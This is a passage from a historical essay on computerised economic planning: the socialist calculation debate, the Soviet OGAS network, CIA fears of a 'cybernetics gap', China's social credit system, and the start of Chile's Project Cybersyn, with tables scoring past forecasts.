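The planners could also reach this answer by successive approximation. They would begin by ordering only the 12 tonnes of steel and 18 of coal. Making those takes another 7.8 tonnes of steel and 6.6 of coal, so they would order 19.8 and 24.6 tonnes in the second draft, and 23.3 and 28.4 in the third. Each draft roughly halves the remaining gap, and after ten revisions the plan is within 0.02 tonnes of the exact figures.

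Now suppose that the mine's manager reports needing 0.4 tonnes of steel per tonne of coal when the true figure is 0.3, perhaps to keep a reserve in case deliveries are late. The computer solves the new equations correctly and gets about 32.1 tonnes of steel and 34.3 of coal, which is 19 per cent too much steel and 7 per cent too much coal. A faster computer would only reach the same wrong totals sooner. When the plants carry out the plan, the public still receives its 12 and 18 tonnes, so the plan looks like a success. The only sign of the error is 3.4 tonnes of unused steel at the mine.

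### From millions of years to minutes

The sceptics had good reason to worry about the size of the calculation. Cockshott's *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* (1990) cited Alec Nove, a British specialist on the Soviet economy. Nove had put the number of distinct Soviet products at 12 million and had quoted a Soviet economist who said that the world's entire population would need millions of years to solve the equations for Ukraine's plan alone.

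The standard way to solve such equations is elimination, which removes the unknowns one at a time. It takes about (2/3)*n*³ operations for *n* equations, so doubling the number of products multiplies the work by eight. For 12 million products, the total is about 1.15 × 10²¹ operations. Five billion people, each doing one operation a minute day and night, would need about 440,000 years, so the Soviet economist was exaggerating, but not wildly. A computer doing a million operations a second would need about 36 million years. One doing 10¹⁸ a second, as the largest machines now can, would need about 19 minutes at full speed.

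Better methods could make the calculation practical without faster hardware. Cottrell and Cockshott estimated times for 10 million products on a mid-1980s supercomputer, using somewhat rougher assumptions. Elimination would have taken 1.5 million years, and twenty rounds of successive approximation about three years. They then noted that the table of input needs is almost entirely zeros, because a loaf of bread needs flour but no ball bearings. If each product has about 100 direct inputs and the program skips the zeros, successive approximation takes 17 minutes on the same machine.

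Cottrell and Cockshott later tried the method on a cheap personal computer from 2004 (*Against Hayek*, 2007). In the table below, "sparse" means the program skips the zeros.

| Products | Method | Machine | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | Elimination | A million operations a second | About 36 million years |
| 12 million | Elimination | 10¹⁸ operations a second | 19 minutes |
| 10 million | Elimination | Supercomputer, mid-1980s | 1.5 million years |
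| 10 million | Approximation, full table | The same | About 3 years |
| 10 million | Approximation, sparse, 100 inputs each | The same | 17 minutes |
| 1 million | Approximation, sparse, 60 inputs each | Personal computer, 2004 | 68 seconds |

These figures are for a balanced plan, in which each product has one recipe and the planners only need the quantities to match. If they can choose between recipes and want the best plan that the available land, labour and machines allow, they need linear programming, the method Lange relied on for long-term investment. In November 2026 OpenAI's AI found a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps has a reasonable limit however many digits the data contain. This solved one of the two big open problems in optimisation, according to Huiberts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly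 LP!*. The result helps with the computing half of the dispute, where the sceptics had already lost most of the argument, but it doesn't stop a mine's managers from asking for too much steel.

The sceptics still have one strong argument about computing. Lange's original equations describe a full market equilibrium, in which every consumer and firm makes its best choice at once. Cottrell and Cockshott cite a 2006 proof that finding such an equilibrium can be NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast as the number of participants grows. They add that the proof also counts against the market, because millions of traders could not find the equilibrium either. If so, Lange and his critics were comparing planning with something no real economy achieves.

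### The knowledge problem

Hayek made his better argument in 1945, in "The Use of Knowledge in Society". If someone possessed all the relevant facts, he wrote, the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic. But he argued that nobody can collect all the facts a planner needs, because they are dispersed, changing and often unspoken. This argument is now known as the *knowledge problem*.

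Cockshott and Cottrell (1997), in *Information and Economics*, set out Hayek's reasoning at length before they attack it. Hayek had in mind facts such as a machine that stands idle for part of the week or a worker whose skill nobody is using. Such facts are useful only to people who can act on them, so he wanted to leave decisions to "the man on the spot". That person also needs some information about the rest of the economy, which prices provide. If a source of tin closes, the price rises, and users around the world economise on tin without having to know why.

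The manager who lied about his steel illustrates only part of this problem. An honest manager might report 0.3 tonnes because the mine has always used 0.3. The mine might need only 0.25 if someone rearranged the pit props, but nobody will discover this until a rise in the price of steel gives someone a reason to try. Until then, the planners cannot collect the right number because it does not exist yet.

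Cockshott and Cottrell have written the fullest case that planning is now computable, but they do not defend Lange's version. In 1993 they agreed with Mises that planners could not solve for a full equilibrium in advance. Planners would have to know what consumers would buy at prices no shop had ever charged.

In their own scheme, workers receive certificates for their hours of work and still spend them in shops on consumer goods. Planners calculate how many hours went into each product, including the hours in its inputs. The next plan calls for more of a product if shoppers will pay more than that number of hours for it, and less if they will not pay that many. The computer then calculates how much steel, coal and everything else factories need to make the planned consumer goods, as in the example of the two plants. An innovation budget would fund new ideas, and at least two agencies would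 share it so that inventors refused by one could apply to another.

Cottrell and Cockshott argue against Hayek that much economic knowledge is no longer in anyone's head. Nobody knows every part of an Airbus A340, they point out, because the list is too long for a human being, but a database holds it. Hayek's examples had included the special knowledge of shippers, and by the 1970s American Airlines was selling seats through a central computer system called SABRE. This reply is good but limited, because people have to record parts and bookings anyway to build the aeroplane or sell the ticket. No one has to record how little steel a mine could manage with, and an airline that plans its seats centrally still buys its fuel and aircraft at market prices.

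Cockshott and Cottrell also answer that knowledge too local to send anywhere can be used where it is. A plant manager who knows which worker is fastest can use that knowledge to meet a target set by central planners. They also think the price in Hayek's tin example gives buyers too little information. If the price has risen because of a strike, a factory should wait, but if the mines are running out, it should redesign its products. They are right that buyers need to know more than the price. But Hayek needed only the weaker claim that prices convey a good deal of information with little effort, and the tin example still supports that.

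Their most original argument is a count of messages. In a market with *n* firms and *m* suppliers for each, every firm asks its suppliers for prices, receives quotations, sends orders and gets delivery notes, which makes 4*nm* messages a round. In a planned economy the centre issues the orders and the price messages disappear, which leaves 2*nm*. With a thousand firms and fifty suppliers each, that is 200,000 messages a round in the market and 100,000 under the plan. The planned economy would also need fewer rounds, because the computer could calculate where the economy should end up before anyone moved any goods.

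However, the saving begins only in the second round, because in the first each firm has to send the planners its whole list of input needs. Cockshott and Cottrell assume that technology then stays the same. If every firm's needs changed in every round, the firms would have to resend their lists each time, and by the same formula the saving would disappear. Real economies fall between these two cases, and Hayek's argument was largely about change. The count also measures the length of a message and not its truth, so the mine's false report of 0.4 counts the same as a true report of 0.3.

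Their labour accounts offer some protection against that kind of falsehood. If a mine claimed too much steel, its coal would appear to take more labour per tonne, counting the labour used to make the steel, and planners could compare it with other mines. This comparison should work well for coal, which many mines produce, but badly for a product that only one factory makes. In a market, the mine pays for any steel it hoards.

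### The Austrian answer

Mises's followers, usually called the Austrian school, reply that computing doesn't solve the problem. According to Lavoie, the problem was that nobody could set up the equations, not that there were too many to solve. He even criticized Hayek for reprinting Barone and for mentioning the difficulty of the arithmetic, because this suggested that better computers might one day matter. *The Unjustified Shift in the Debate Toward Statics* (2014), published on the website of the Spanish economist Jesús Huerta de Soto, repeats the complaint that economists mistook a problem about obtaining knowledge for one about algebra.

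Lavoie had a point, but Hayek did use the argument from arithmetic. Cockshott and Cottrell note that he was still using it in the 1950s, when he appealed to Pareto's judgement that nobody could solve the equations in practice. A forecaster who gives two reasons may still be right if one of them fails, but he deserves less credit, and his supporters should not write as if he had never given the failed reason.

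Lavoie claimed that entrepreneurs create much of the data by trying things out, sometimes losing their own money. Cottrell and Cockshott agree that experiments are needed but deny that only capitalists can run them. Their innovation budget might work, but no country has tried it, and both sides are guessing how people would behave when risking public money instead of their own.

The obvious evidence is the fate of the Soviet Union and its allies. The introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's article treats it as proof that he had been "correct all along". The economists Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024), who trace the debate from 1920, write that the collapse discredited central planning for more than a generation. They think the problem Mises raised still matters because many people still hold the aims of socialism. Cottrell and Cockshott blame the failure partly on bad policy and partly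 on timing. They estimate that computers became powerful enough for detailed planning only in the mid-1980s, just as governments were giving up on it.

Soviet planning would have failed under either explanation, so its failure does not show which one is right. A better test would be a country that had enough computing power, abolished the market for machines and materials, and planned in full detail. No such country has existed since the mid-1980s, so Lange's larger hope has not come true, but the claim that it never could remains unproven.

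Planners in Lange's day were far from that test, mainly because they lacked detailed data. Cottrell and Cockshott report that the first Soviet table of input needs, built in 1960, distinguished only 157 products. A computer performing a million operations a second could have solved its equations in under three seconds, but the table was far too coarse for practical planning. A finer one would have required figures from factories all over the country, which Soviet scientists hoped to collect through a national computer network.

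## The Soviet plan for a national computer network

The Soviet campaign for a national computer network began with Anatoly Kitov, a colonel-engineer who ran the defence ministry's computer centre. In 1952, when Soviet newspapers were calling cybernetics a pseudoscience, he read Wiener's book on the subject in a secret library and decided the newspapers were wrong. Peters (2012), in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, credits him with the first proposal anywhere for a nationwide computer network for civilian use, made in the autumn of 1959.

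Kitov wanted the military to own the computers. According to Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*, he reasoned that the armed forces would have little to compute in peacetime, so their machines could work on economic problems. But he also used his report to attack the defence ministry for neglecting computers, and a commission of the same ministry reviewed it. He lost his post and his Party membership, according to Malinovsky's *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*.

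Kitov's idea fared better than he did. In October 1961, just before a Party congress, the Academy of Sciences published *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, which included a chapter by Kitov. Its editor was Aksel Berg, an engineer and admiral who chaired the Academy's council on cybernetics. The historian Slava Gerovitch summarises the plan in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009). Regional computer centres would collect economic data, planners would use the results to correct the plan, and links between the centres would produce "a single automated system of control of the national economy". In 1962 Berg went further and promised that the machines "will solve the problem of continuous optimal planning and control". Kitov had mainly made a structure claim, whereas Berg was making a judgement claim, with no date or test attached.

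Soviet planners needed help. Reynolds (2017) writes in *The Soviet web* that by 1960 some three million officials were trying to keep track of the economy. According to one forecast, to meet growth targets, planning would need as many people as the whole workforce within twenty years.

### Glushkov's design

In November 1962 Alexei Kosygin, then a deputy prime minister, asked Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician who directed the cybernetics institute in Kyiv, to design a computerised system for managing the economy. Glushkov spent a week at the Central Statistical Administration studying its work, sat in on decisions at Gosplan (the state planning committee), and visited at least a hundred factories, mines and farms in 1963 alone. The project later became known as OGAS, from the Russian for an all-state automated system.

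Accounts of the network's planned size differ. Glushkov remembered a first draft with nearly 100 large centres in industrial cities and about 20,000 smaller ones in enterprises and ministries. His colleague Malinovsky gives about 200 large centres and 10,000 smaller ones. Reynolds describes three tiers, with a hub in Moscow above hundreds of regional centres and 20,000 local computers, and 300,000 people to operate them, whereas Glushkov spoke of two levels. The design may have changed during the 1960s, but every version needed at least 10,000 local sites.

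The local centres would send in figures on production, supplies and other economic matters, along with scientific and technical information. An authorised user anywhere could consult the common data bank after an automatic identity check. The large centres would have fast lines, so an operator could copy a magnetic tape in Vladivostok directly onto one in Moscow. Mathematical models would use the data to help manage the economy.

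Glushkov also wanted electronic receipts to replace cash. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, liked the rest of the plan but warned that this part would only cause controversy. Glushkov took it out and wrote about it separately to the Party's Central Committee, which discussed the letter several times without reaching a decision.

Glushkov told Kosygin that the programme would be harder than the space and nuclear programmes combined, and would cost 20 billion roubles over fifteen years or more. He said the first five years would cost 5 billion and earn back more than that. After fifteen years, he expected a return of at least 100 billion, an estimate he called conservative. Malinovsky adds that Glushkov expected the economy to at least double and hoped to prevent graft.

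### From the first review to the Politburo

Most of what we know about the meetings that followed comes from Glushkov, who dictated his memories to his daughter in January 1982, the month he died. His account is good evidence of what officials did, but it is biased about their motives.

The first commission to review his plan, in 1964, cut all the economics and kept only the network. The discarded pages were top secret, so officials burned them and did not let his institute keep a copy. Starovsky, who headed the Central Statistical Administration, objected that Lenin had founded the agency and that it already supplied enough information. That November the government gave the plan to Starovsky's agency to rework. His staff spent two years counting the documents that reached two remote branches, and a second commission rejected the result.

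Gosplan took over the project in 1966. By 1968 it had produced a decree under which each ministry would build its own system, on the assumption that the systems would merge later, but it had produced no design. Meanwhile Kosygin, by then prime minister, had found a cheaper alternative in an economic reform proposed by economists, who told him it would cost no more than the paper its decree was printed on.

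News of the ARPANET, the American computer network that later grew into the internet, revived the project at the end of the decade. A new commission proposed a powerful state committee to build OGAS, supported by ten to fifteen research institutes. Every member agreed except the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov.

The Politburo, the Party's highest body, considered the proposal on 1 October 1970. The two men whose backing Glushkov most needed were away. The Party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, was in Baku for an anniversary, and Kosygin was in Egypt for President Nasser's funeral. Garbuzov told the meeting about a poultry farm near Minsk where a computer switched on music whenever a hen laid an egg. He said the country should automate all its poultry farms first and then think about a national system.

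The Politburo adopted a counterproposal that reduced the new state committee to a department of an existing one and again dropped the economic models. By Glushkov's account, the plan kept a network of computing centres, but only as hardware. Reynolds writes that the Politburo allowed computers at key production sites but no links between them. That description at least fits what followed, since the national network never opened.

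Glushkov learned two years later that Garbuzov had also gone to Kosygin and warned him that the Central Committee would use the new state committee to monitor his decisions. If so, the decisive argument was about who would supervise whom.

### The factory systems

The ministries built separate systems. Glushkov's institute had already made one for a television factory in Lviv, where a team of about fifteen engineers finished it on site in two years. A second, at the Kuntsevo radio plant near Moscow, was meant as a standard package for managing factories that made machines and instruments. *Memoires of Victor Glushkov*, a fuller version of the 1982 recordings, reports that nine ministries were ordered to base 600 systems on the Kuntsevo model, but that most of them just put its name on their own designs. Only the Ministry of Machine Building really adopted the standard, and it had at least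 50 systems at large plants. That figure is a minimum for the country, because other ministries ran their own systems.

The best-documented gains came from an earlier, narrower use of computers to guide single industrial processes. In 1959 leading automation specialists insisted that a general-purpose computer could never do this. Glushkov's institute finished a general-purpose computer for this work, the Dnipro, in July 1961. During its development, an older computer in Kyiv received readings by telegraph from a steelworks and advised the operators there. A batch of steel took about twelve minutes to make, but operators tended to stop early to avoid burning off too much carbon, then waited more than half an hour for a test and often had to start again. With the computer's advice, output rose by at least 10 per cent. At a soda plant the gain was 4 per cent.

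Glushkov's team invited the plants to compare three days under their best operators with three days under any operator who had the computer's help. The team says the operators with the computer did much better at every plant. Three days is a short trial, and the developers were reporting on their own product. But their claims about capacity were modest and numerical, and the plant directors wanted more. Andrei Kirilenko, a senior Party official, was less impressed, and told Glushkov that he could raise a plant's output by 5 per cent just by making a speech there.

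### Why there was no network

Peters (2016), in *How Not to Network a Nation*, blames unregulated competition between self-interested institutions for the plan's failure. He argues that Soviet ministries behaved like rival firms, while the Americans built their network with state money and cooperation. Gerovitch also blames the bureaucracy but puts more weight on power. In his account, computerised decisions threatened officials at every level, and they stopped the reform with repeated reviews and reorganisations. In his article *InterNyet* (2008), quoted in *A lost cyber utopia* (2020), he writes that the reformers relied on "a technological tool whose uses the government itself defined".

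The other obvious explanation is a shortage of computers. A count in January 1970 found about 5,500 in the Soviet Union, compared with 62,500 in the United States. The 20,000 planned local centres would have needed nearly four times as many computers as the Soviet Union had. Lithuania had nine in 1968. The Moscow institute set up in 1963 to develop the economic system received its first computer, which was slow and unreliable, in 1967 and installed it in a high school.

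This shortage is enough to explain why OGAS could not have worked at full size in the 1970s, but not why there was no small civilian network, which would have needed only a few computers. The Moscow institute linked its poor machine to a better one in Leningrad, and Kyiv had processed data sent from a research ship in the Atlantic. The defence ministry was building its own network. When the economists asked to share it in the mid-1960s, the military replied that it already got all the money it asked for while the economists got nothing, and "If we cooperate, neither of us will get any money." That reply and the fate of the Kuntsevo standard are both strong evidence for Peters. By then the ministries were keeping their own computers and systems, and most still would not accept a common design.

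Much of the evidence for the institutional explanation comes from people whose projects lost, which weakens it. Garbuzov, the finance minister, was asked for 20 billion roubles on the promise of a fivefold return, and he had reasonable grounds to refuse. He may have been protecting his ministry and also been right about the money.

False reporting and Hayek's knowledge problem matter more than ministries or hardware to the question of whether OGAS would have worked if the Politburo had paid for it. Reynolds notes that Soviet managers got things done through personal favours outside the official channels. A factory that had obtained its steel through a favour would have been unlikely to report it. This seems the best reason to doubt Berg's optimal plan, but it cannot explain why nobody built the network, because officials dismantled the project before any factory had sent it any data. The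 objections that Glushkov recalled also had little to do with dishonest data, since his opponents talked about Lenin, the cost and the hens.

### The ARPANET's smaller aim

The ARPANET first connected two computers on 29 October 1969, from Los Angeles to Stanford, as Gizmodo recounts. It was built to let research groups share computers. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the computing office of the Pentagon's research agency, had been funding groups around the country, but the systems they developed could not exchange data. In 1963 he wrote to urge them to adopt common standards. Ministries in Moscow were about to have the same difficulty, but Licklider's office funded the groups he was writing to.

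In the Baltic Worlds essay, Gerovitch suggests that the American network was feasible perhaps because its aim was humble. No official stood to lose control of a ministry because of it. Peters would give more of the credit to public money and a collaborative research culture, and we can't tell from a single success which mattered more. The two projects were also less alike than the phrase "Soviet internet" implies. The ARPANET succeeded at sharing computers, which is very little evidence about whether any network could have planned an economy.

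### Scoring the claims

Berg and Kitov gave no dates, so the table uses a fifteen-year limit for their predictions. The table also includes a claim by Soviet economists who returned from visits to the United States in the early 1970s and described computers there as a passing fad.

| Forecast | Kind | Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation specialists, 1959: a general-purpose computer can never control an industrial process | Capacity, from sceptics | No factory uses one for this by 1974 | Did not come true |
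| Unnamed forecasters, about 1960: planning will need the equivalent of the whole workforce within twenty years | Schedule, from alarmists | Planning staff approach that number by 1980 | Did not come true, though growth also missed the targets it assumed |
| Kitov, 1961: linked centres will form one control system for the economy | Structure | Planners manage the economy through a single network by 1976 | Did not come true |
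| Berg, 1962: machines will solve continuous optimal planning | Judgement | Computers keep the national plan up to date and no one can find a better one, by 1977 | Did not come true |
| Glushkov, 1960s: electronic receipts can replace cash | Capacity | Most payments are electronic | Came true in another form: through banks and card companies |
| Glushkov, 1960s: OGAS will repay its first 5 billion roubles within five years | Schedule | Measured savings exceed the cost | Cannot be scored: the government never funded it |
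| ARPANET's planners, 1960s: research groups can share computers over a network | Capacity | Researchers regularly use distant machines | Came true |
| Soviet economists, early 1970s: computers are a passing fad | Capacity, from sceptics | American demand falls and stays low | Did not come true |

Malinovsky goes further and sees the internet as fulfilling Glushkov's predictions. That stretches the phrase "in another form" too far, because Glushkov's network was supposed to manage a national economy, which the internet does not do.

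Glushkov's warning to the Politburo is harder to score, partly because Malinovsky's book gives two versions of it. Malinovsky writes that Glushkov said the economy would collapse unless the country returned to OGAS by the end of the 1970s. Glushkov's own version, which he dictated in 1982 when he already knew how the decade had gone, was that the economy would run into such problems in the second half of the 1970s that the leadership would be forced to return to the question. The problems did come. Party congresses went on mentioning OGAS, but Reynolds writes that by the time Glushkov died, the leadership had pinned its hopes on limited market reforms.

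## Forecasts about a rival: Soviet cybernetics and Chinese social credit

While Soviet officials were cutting back the plans for a national network, some American officials feared that such a network would win the Cold War for the Soviet Union. They had read the promises Berg and Kitov made to Soviet readers. In 1963 an American reviewer of *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism* suggested that cybernetics might be one of the weapons the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had in mind when he threatened to "bury" the West.

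### The cybernetics gap

An analyst named John Ford led a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) task force on Soviet cybernetics. Gerovitch recounts in Baltic Worlds that on 15 October 1962 Ford briefed Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other senior officials at the home of the defence secretary, Robert McNamara. Ford was describing a "fundamentally cybernetic strategy" for building communism when news of Soviet missiles in Cuba arrived.

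Officials asked Ford for more information even during the missile crisis. On 17 October he sent a summary to Arthur Schlesinger, a special assistant to President John F. Kennedy, writing as a private citizen because the CIA had no official position on the subject. He wrote that the communist countries had a joint programme to win through cybernetics and that the United States had none. Three days later Schlesinger told Robert Kennedy that by 1970 the USSR might have "a radically new production technology", with self-teaching computers managing whole enterprises or groups of industries. He concluded that "we are finished" if Americans went on neglecting cybernetics.

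Kosygin asked Glushkov to design a network only the month after Schlesinger made his forecast, and in 1970 the Politburo rejected even the state committee that was to build it. Read strictly, Schlesinger's "may" makes his forecast impossible to refute, but his phrase "we are finished" shows that he considered the outcome more than a remote possibility.

The CIA kept raising the alarm after the crisis. In February 1964 its analysts reported that architects and engineers were drawing up plans for the Moscow centre of an automated economic information system, on a site already selected. The institute that was supposed to develop the system had no computer and no building of its own, and its staff were crammed into a few rooms. Their new building took more than ten years to complete. In January 1965 the analysts expected computer centres to have regional links by 1967, but the institute did not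 receive its first computer until that year. Most of the centres had a single machine, which was not connected to any other and which they were unwilling to share. Also in 1967, an American Air Force colonel warned in print that a "cybernated" command centre in Moscow might impose its system on the United States.

The best-known figure comes from the CIA's *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966), which counted 350 Soviet computer centres, up from 240 a year earlier. The CIA expected a Unified Information Network to become the "nervous system" of the Soviet government, and thought these centres "might become nodes" in it. A footnote describes the 110 additional centres as "built or identified" during 1965, so some of them may have been older centres that the CIA had only just found. The centres would also have to be connected before they became nodes. The report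 acknowledged that the work was at an early stage and that the network would need several thousand more centres, but still concluded that Soviet efforts had accelerated markedly.

### How the analysts went wrong

Gerovitch argues that the analysts mistook the enthusiasm of Soviet cyberneticians for government policy. The 1966 report supports him, since its unclassified references are largely Soviet journals, newspapers and conference papers, though there was also a separate list of classified sources. Scientists who wrote in these publications that cybernetics would guide society were often asking for money and approval, and most had received little of either.

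But the analysts had some official statements to go on. The Party programme of 1961 promised wide use of computers in planning and management, and in March 1966 the government newspaper *Izvestia* reported a decree on a state network of computing centres. The CIA was right that the Soviet leadership had endorsed the idea, but wrong to assume that money, machines and cooperation between ministries would follow. The ministries were far from monolithic and would not even share their computers. Yet in an unclassified study of Soviet artificial intelligence, the CIA (1964) reasoned that machines able to optimise major decisions would greatly help "a relatively monolithic system, such as the Soviet one".

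Published sources contained plenty of bad news, so relying on them was not a mistake either. Holland (1967), in *Soviet Cybernetics*, a digest from the American research organisation RAND, presented articles on the troubles of the Soviet computer industry. The ministry that made the computers supplied them without input and output devices or standard programs. Such devices broke down nearly every day, and magnetic tape could hold data for no more than a month. Americans could also observe the field in person, as Feigenbaum did while attending a congress in Moscow, and he recorded what he had seen in *Soviet cybernetics and computer sciences, 1960*.

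Another CIA office did much better with the same decree. *Prospects for Computers in the Soviet Economy* appeared in January 1967, three months after the report on the 350 centres. It counted fewer than 500 computers in use in the Soviet economy, against more than 15,000 in the American one. The Hungarian émigré George Paloczi-Horvath had warned the White House in 1963 of a coming "computer-gap". There was a gap, but the Soviet Union was the country behind.

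The 1967 paper then used a Soviet expert's figure of 10 quadrillion operations a year to estimate that a fully computerised economy would require 14,000 computers. That estimate is unreliable, because about 320 machines running constantly at the top speed of the BESM-6, the newest Soviet model, could have done the same arithmetic. The paper's other evidence was stronger. Accountants still did most of their work with abacuses and desk calculators. Obsolete computers often stayed in use long after better models existed, because plant managers were reluctant to make a change that usually reduced bonuses. Soviet economists disagreed about whether computers could or should direct the economy, and the opponents thought this was at least fifteen to twenty years away.

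The decree of March 1966 gave the network to the Central Statistical Administration, and the authors concluded that the network was meant to handle economic information, not to direct all planning or to automate Gosplan's work. They forecast that it would be finished "well after 1970" and that for the next decade the Soviets would probably concentrate on local uses with immediate benefits. One such use they cited, a method for scheduling construction work, had already spread from 18 projects in 1964 to almost 300 in 1965.

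Ford stood to gain if the threat seemed larger, though he may well have been sincere. *A Brief History of Cybernetics in the United States* (Umpleby, 2008) reports that he belonged to a Washington lunch club that founded the American Society for Cybernetics in 1964. Umpleby, a later president of the society, attributes its founding more to the Cold War than to the scientific conferences where the field had begun. After the "missile gap" of the 1960 election, people in Washington had begun talking about a "cybernetics gap", and some officials feared that the country would fall behind unless it funded its own research.

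### The Wiesner panel

In November 1962 President Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to compare what the two countries were doing. Wiesner, an electrical engineer who regarded Norbert Wiener as a mentor, gathered a panel. Its members included a physiologist, a psychologist, a mathematician, two computer scientists and the economists Leonid Hurwicz and Kenneth Arrow. Herbert Simon also took part. The panel met several times in 1963 and judged the threat unfounded, but Kennedy's assassination and Wiesner's resignation ended the study.

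The panel's members could judge whether the Soviet plans would work, whereas Ford's task force had mainly collected them. Arrow had begun assessing the plans before the panel existed, in a letter of 1 November 1962. He found that Soviet mathematical planning amounted to no more than the operations research American corporations already did. The Soviets were collecting a great deal of economic data, he wrote, but nobody had worked out how to use it well. He doubted that computers would give even the United States a perfectly stable economy, and thought they might serve only as "a mystical symbol of accuracy".

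Wiesner went to the Soviet Union to check for himself in 1964, after leaving office. The only modern automated production plant he could find bottled champagne. He should have found more in a country about to automate whole industries, though one visitor's tour proves little about a country that size, and the CIA knew of experimental control systems for steel mills.

In his 1991 memoirs, Simon recalled that the panel had dismissed the CIA's document as "a fairy story". He joked that the panel had been too honest, because a verdict of real danger would have brought American AI research all the money it could use for years. Simon was writing almost thirty years after the events, and the story flatters him. Still, the panel's verdict deserves extra weight because it went against the interests of some of its members. Their honesty may have lost them little money, since from 1963 the Pentagon's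 research agency funded AI so generously that Marvin Minsky of MIT later called it "heaven".

### One score for every citizen

In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to build a "social credit" system by 2020. It would reward people and companies with good records and penalise the others. In a motto quoted in The Wire China's *The Grand Experiment* (2023), the government promised a society in which "the untrustworthy are unable to move a single step".

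Many foreign journalists and politicians took this to mean that every citizen would soon have a single score, calculated from camera footage and online activity, that would determine their place in society. In October 2018 the American vice president, Mike Pence, said that China's rulers aimed to have "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life" by 2020. In *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real*, Horsley replied that no such system existed, at least as people generally described it.

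The deadline passed without a national score. *China's social credit score*, by MERICS, a German research institute on China, describes the system as "lowly digitalized, highly fragmented" and mainly concerned with businesses. The Diplomat's *China's Social Credit System* (2021) cites another MERICS study, of official documents from 2003 to 2020, in which companies made up 73.3 per cent of mentions of the system's targets. Many of those documents were already public when foreign critics made their forecasts, so anyone who had read widely in them could have noticed the emphasis on companies.

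Some local governments did give residents points, so the critics' claims had some basis. SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a brief from a Stanford University centre, summarises a 2024 study by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas of one such scheme. The scheme monitored and rewarded government employees more intensively than ordinary citizens, and rural residents faced more penalties and had fewer chances of a reward than city residents. This was social scoring, and it was unfair, but it was one of many experiments run by different agencies, and foreign critics had mistaken these local trials for the national design.

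The central government later restricted the local schemes. The Wire China reports that it issued a series of high-level documents against overzealous uses, and that many schemes changed greatly or closed. Adam Knight, a researcher at Leiden University, spoke of a "post-social credit era". That phrase may overstate the change, since the government issued another action plan for the system, covering 2024 and 2025. According to the consultancy MS Advisory, individuals still had no unified score in 2026, and policy work centred on companies. MS Advisory has reason to stress the rules for companies because it advises foreign businesses, but its account agrees with the earlier research.

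Some of the alarm was justified. The system does use blacklists to punish people and companies. More importantly, MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021* found that more invasive domestic security platforms had "advanced rapidly" with far fewer limitations than social credit. Forecasters who expected the Chinese state to watch its citizens more closely through digital technology were right, though many named the wrong system.

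The table scores the main forecasts from both cases, along with the Chinese government's own promise of an honest society.

| Forecast | Kind | Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlesinger, 1962: the USSR may have self-teaching computers managing whole industries by 1970 | Schedule and capacity, from an alarmist | Such computers run several large enterprises | Did not come true |
| CIA, 1965: Soviet computer centres will have regional links by 1967 | Schedule, from alarmists | Centres in the same region routinely exchange data | Did not come true |
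| CIA, 1967: the Soviet network will not be complete until well after 1970 | Schedule, from sceptics | No complete network by 1975 | Came true |
| Foreign critics, after 2014: every Chinese citizen will have a single score by 2020 | Schedule and structure, from alarmists | One national score covers all adults | Did not come true |
| Foreign critics, after 2014: China will extend digital surveillance | Capacity, from alarmists | Security agencies greatly expand their systems | Came true |
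| Chinese government, 2014: social credit will make society honest | Harmony | Observers find much less cheating | Did not come true by 2023, according to The Wire China |

### Judging a rival's plans

The poor forecasts began with what a government or its scientists hoped to do and assumed that an authoritarian state could do it. The better ones considered who would have to cooperate and what those people stood to lose. For example, a later CIA study of Soviet factory computers noted that few factories had local networks and predicted that managers would resist closer links between systems, because tight integration "leaves little room for error or obfuscation".

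Exaggeration about a rival is also unusually hard to correct. Berg's promises helped Soviet cyberneticians ask their government for money, and they helped Americans who wanted the US government to fund its own programme. Neither group would have gained by pointing out that the institute in Moscow had no computer.

In Ford's defence, an intelligence officer is supposed to warn of dangers that probably won't happen, and a false alarm may do less harm than a surprise. That would justify a warning that gave a low probability and named an observation that would raise or lower it. An observation of this kind ended the belief in a missile gap. Satellites began to photograph the Soviet Union in August 1960, and by late 1961 American intelligence could find only four Soviet intercontinental missiles in place, according to The American Prospect (1994). A satellite can't photograph a computer network,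 but analysts could have asked each year how many Soviet centres regularly exchanged data with another. The answer would have been far more informative than the number of centres that might one day do so.

Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by concluding that a danger is imaginary because its most famous version is imaginary. Horsley was right about the score, but a reader who looked no further than the score would have missed the security platforms. Forecasting what a rival government will be able to do to people, by any means, is safer than forecasting the success of one well-known programme.

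## Project Cybersyn in Chile, 1971 to 1973

While Soviet ministries were building separate systems, Chile set out to connect its state factories to a single computer. Chileans had elected a socialist president, Salvador Allende, in 1970 with about 36 per cent of the vote. By the end of 1971 his government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 of the country's most important industries, and it needed a way to manage them. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer with the third-highest post in the state development agency, CORFO, wrote for advice to Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who had been applying cybernetics to companies since the 1950s. Beer arrived in Santiago in November, and within eight days he and Flores's team had a plan.

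The standard history is Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2012), which draws on interviews with Chileans and with Beer. Beer gave his own account in a long addition to the second edition of his main book, *Brain of the Firm*. He had a theory to defend, but he kept a log during the project and reported many of his own failures.

### The Liberty Machine

Beer had already imagined a "Liberty Machine", a set of operations rooms where officials would see current information and act on it at once, guided by expert knowledge rather than bureaucratic politics. In such a government, "competent information is free to act", a phrase Medina quotes in *Project Cybersyn*, an online extract from her book.

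Stafford Beer told the Chileans that even the most advanced countries received their economic statistics about nine months late, and that their governments then paid for elaborate studies to estimate the current state of the economy. He said Chile could overtake them by collecting figures from its factories every day.

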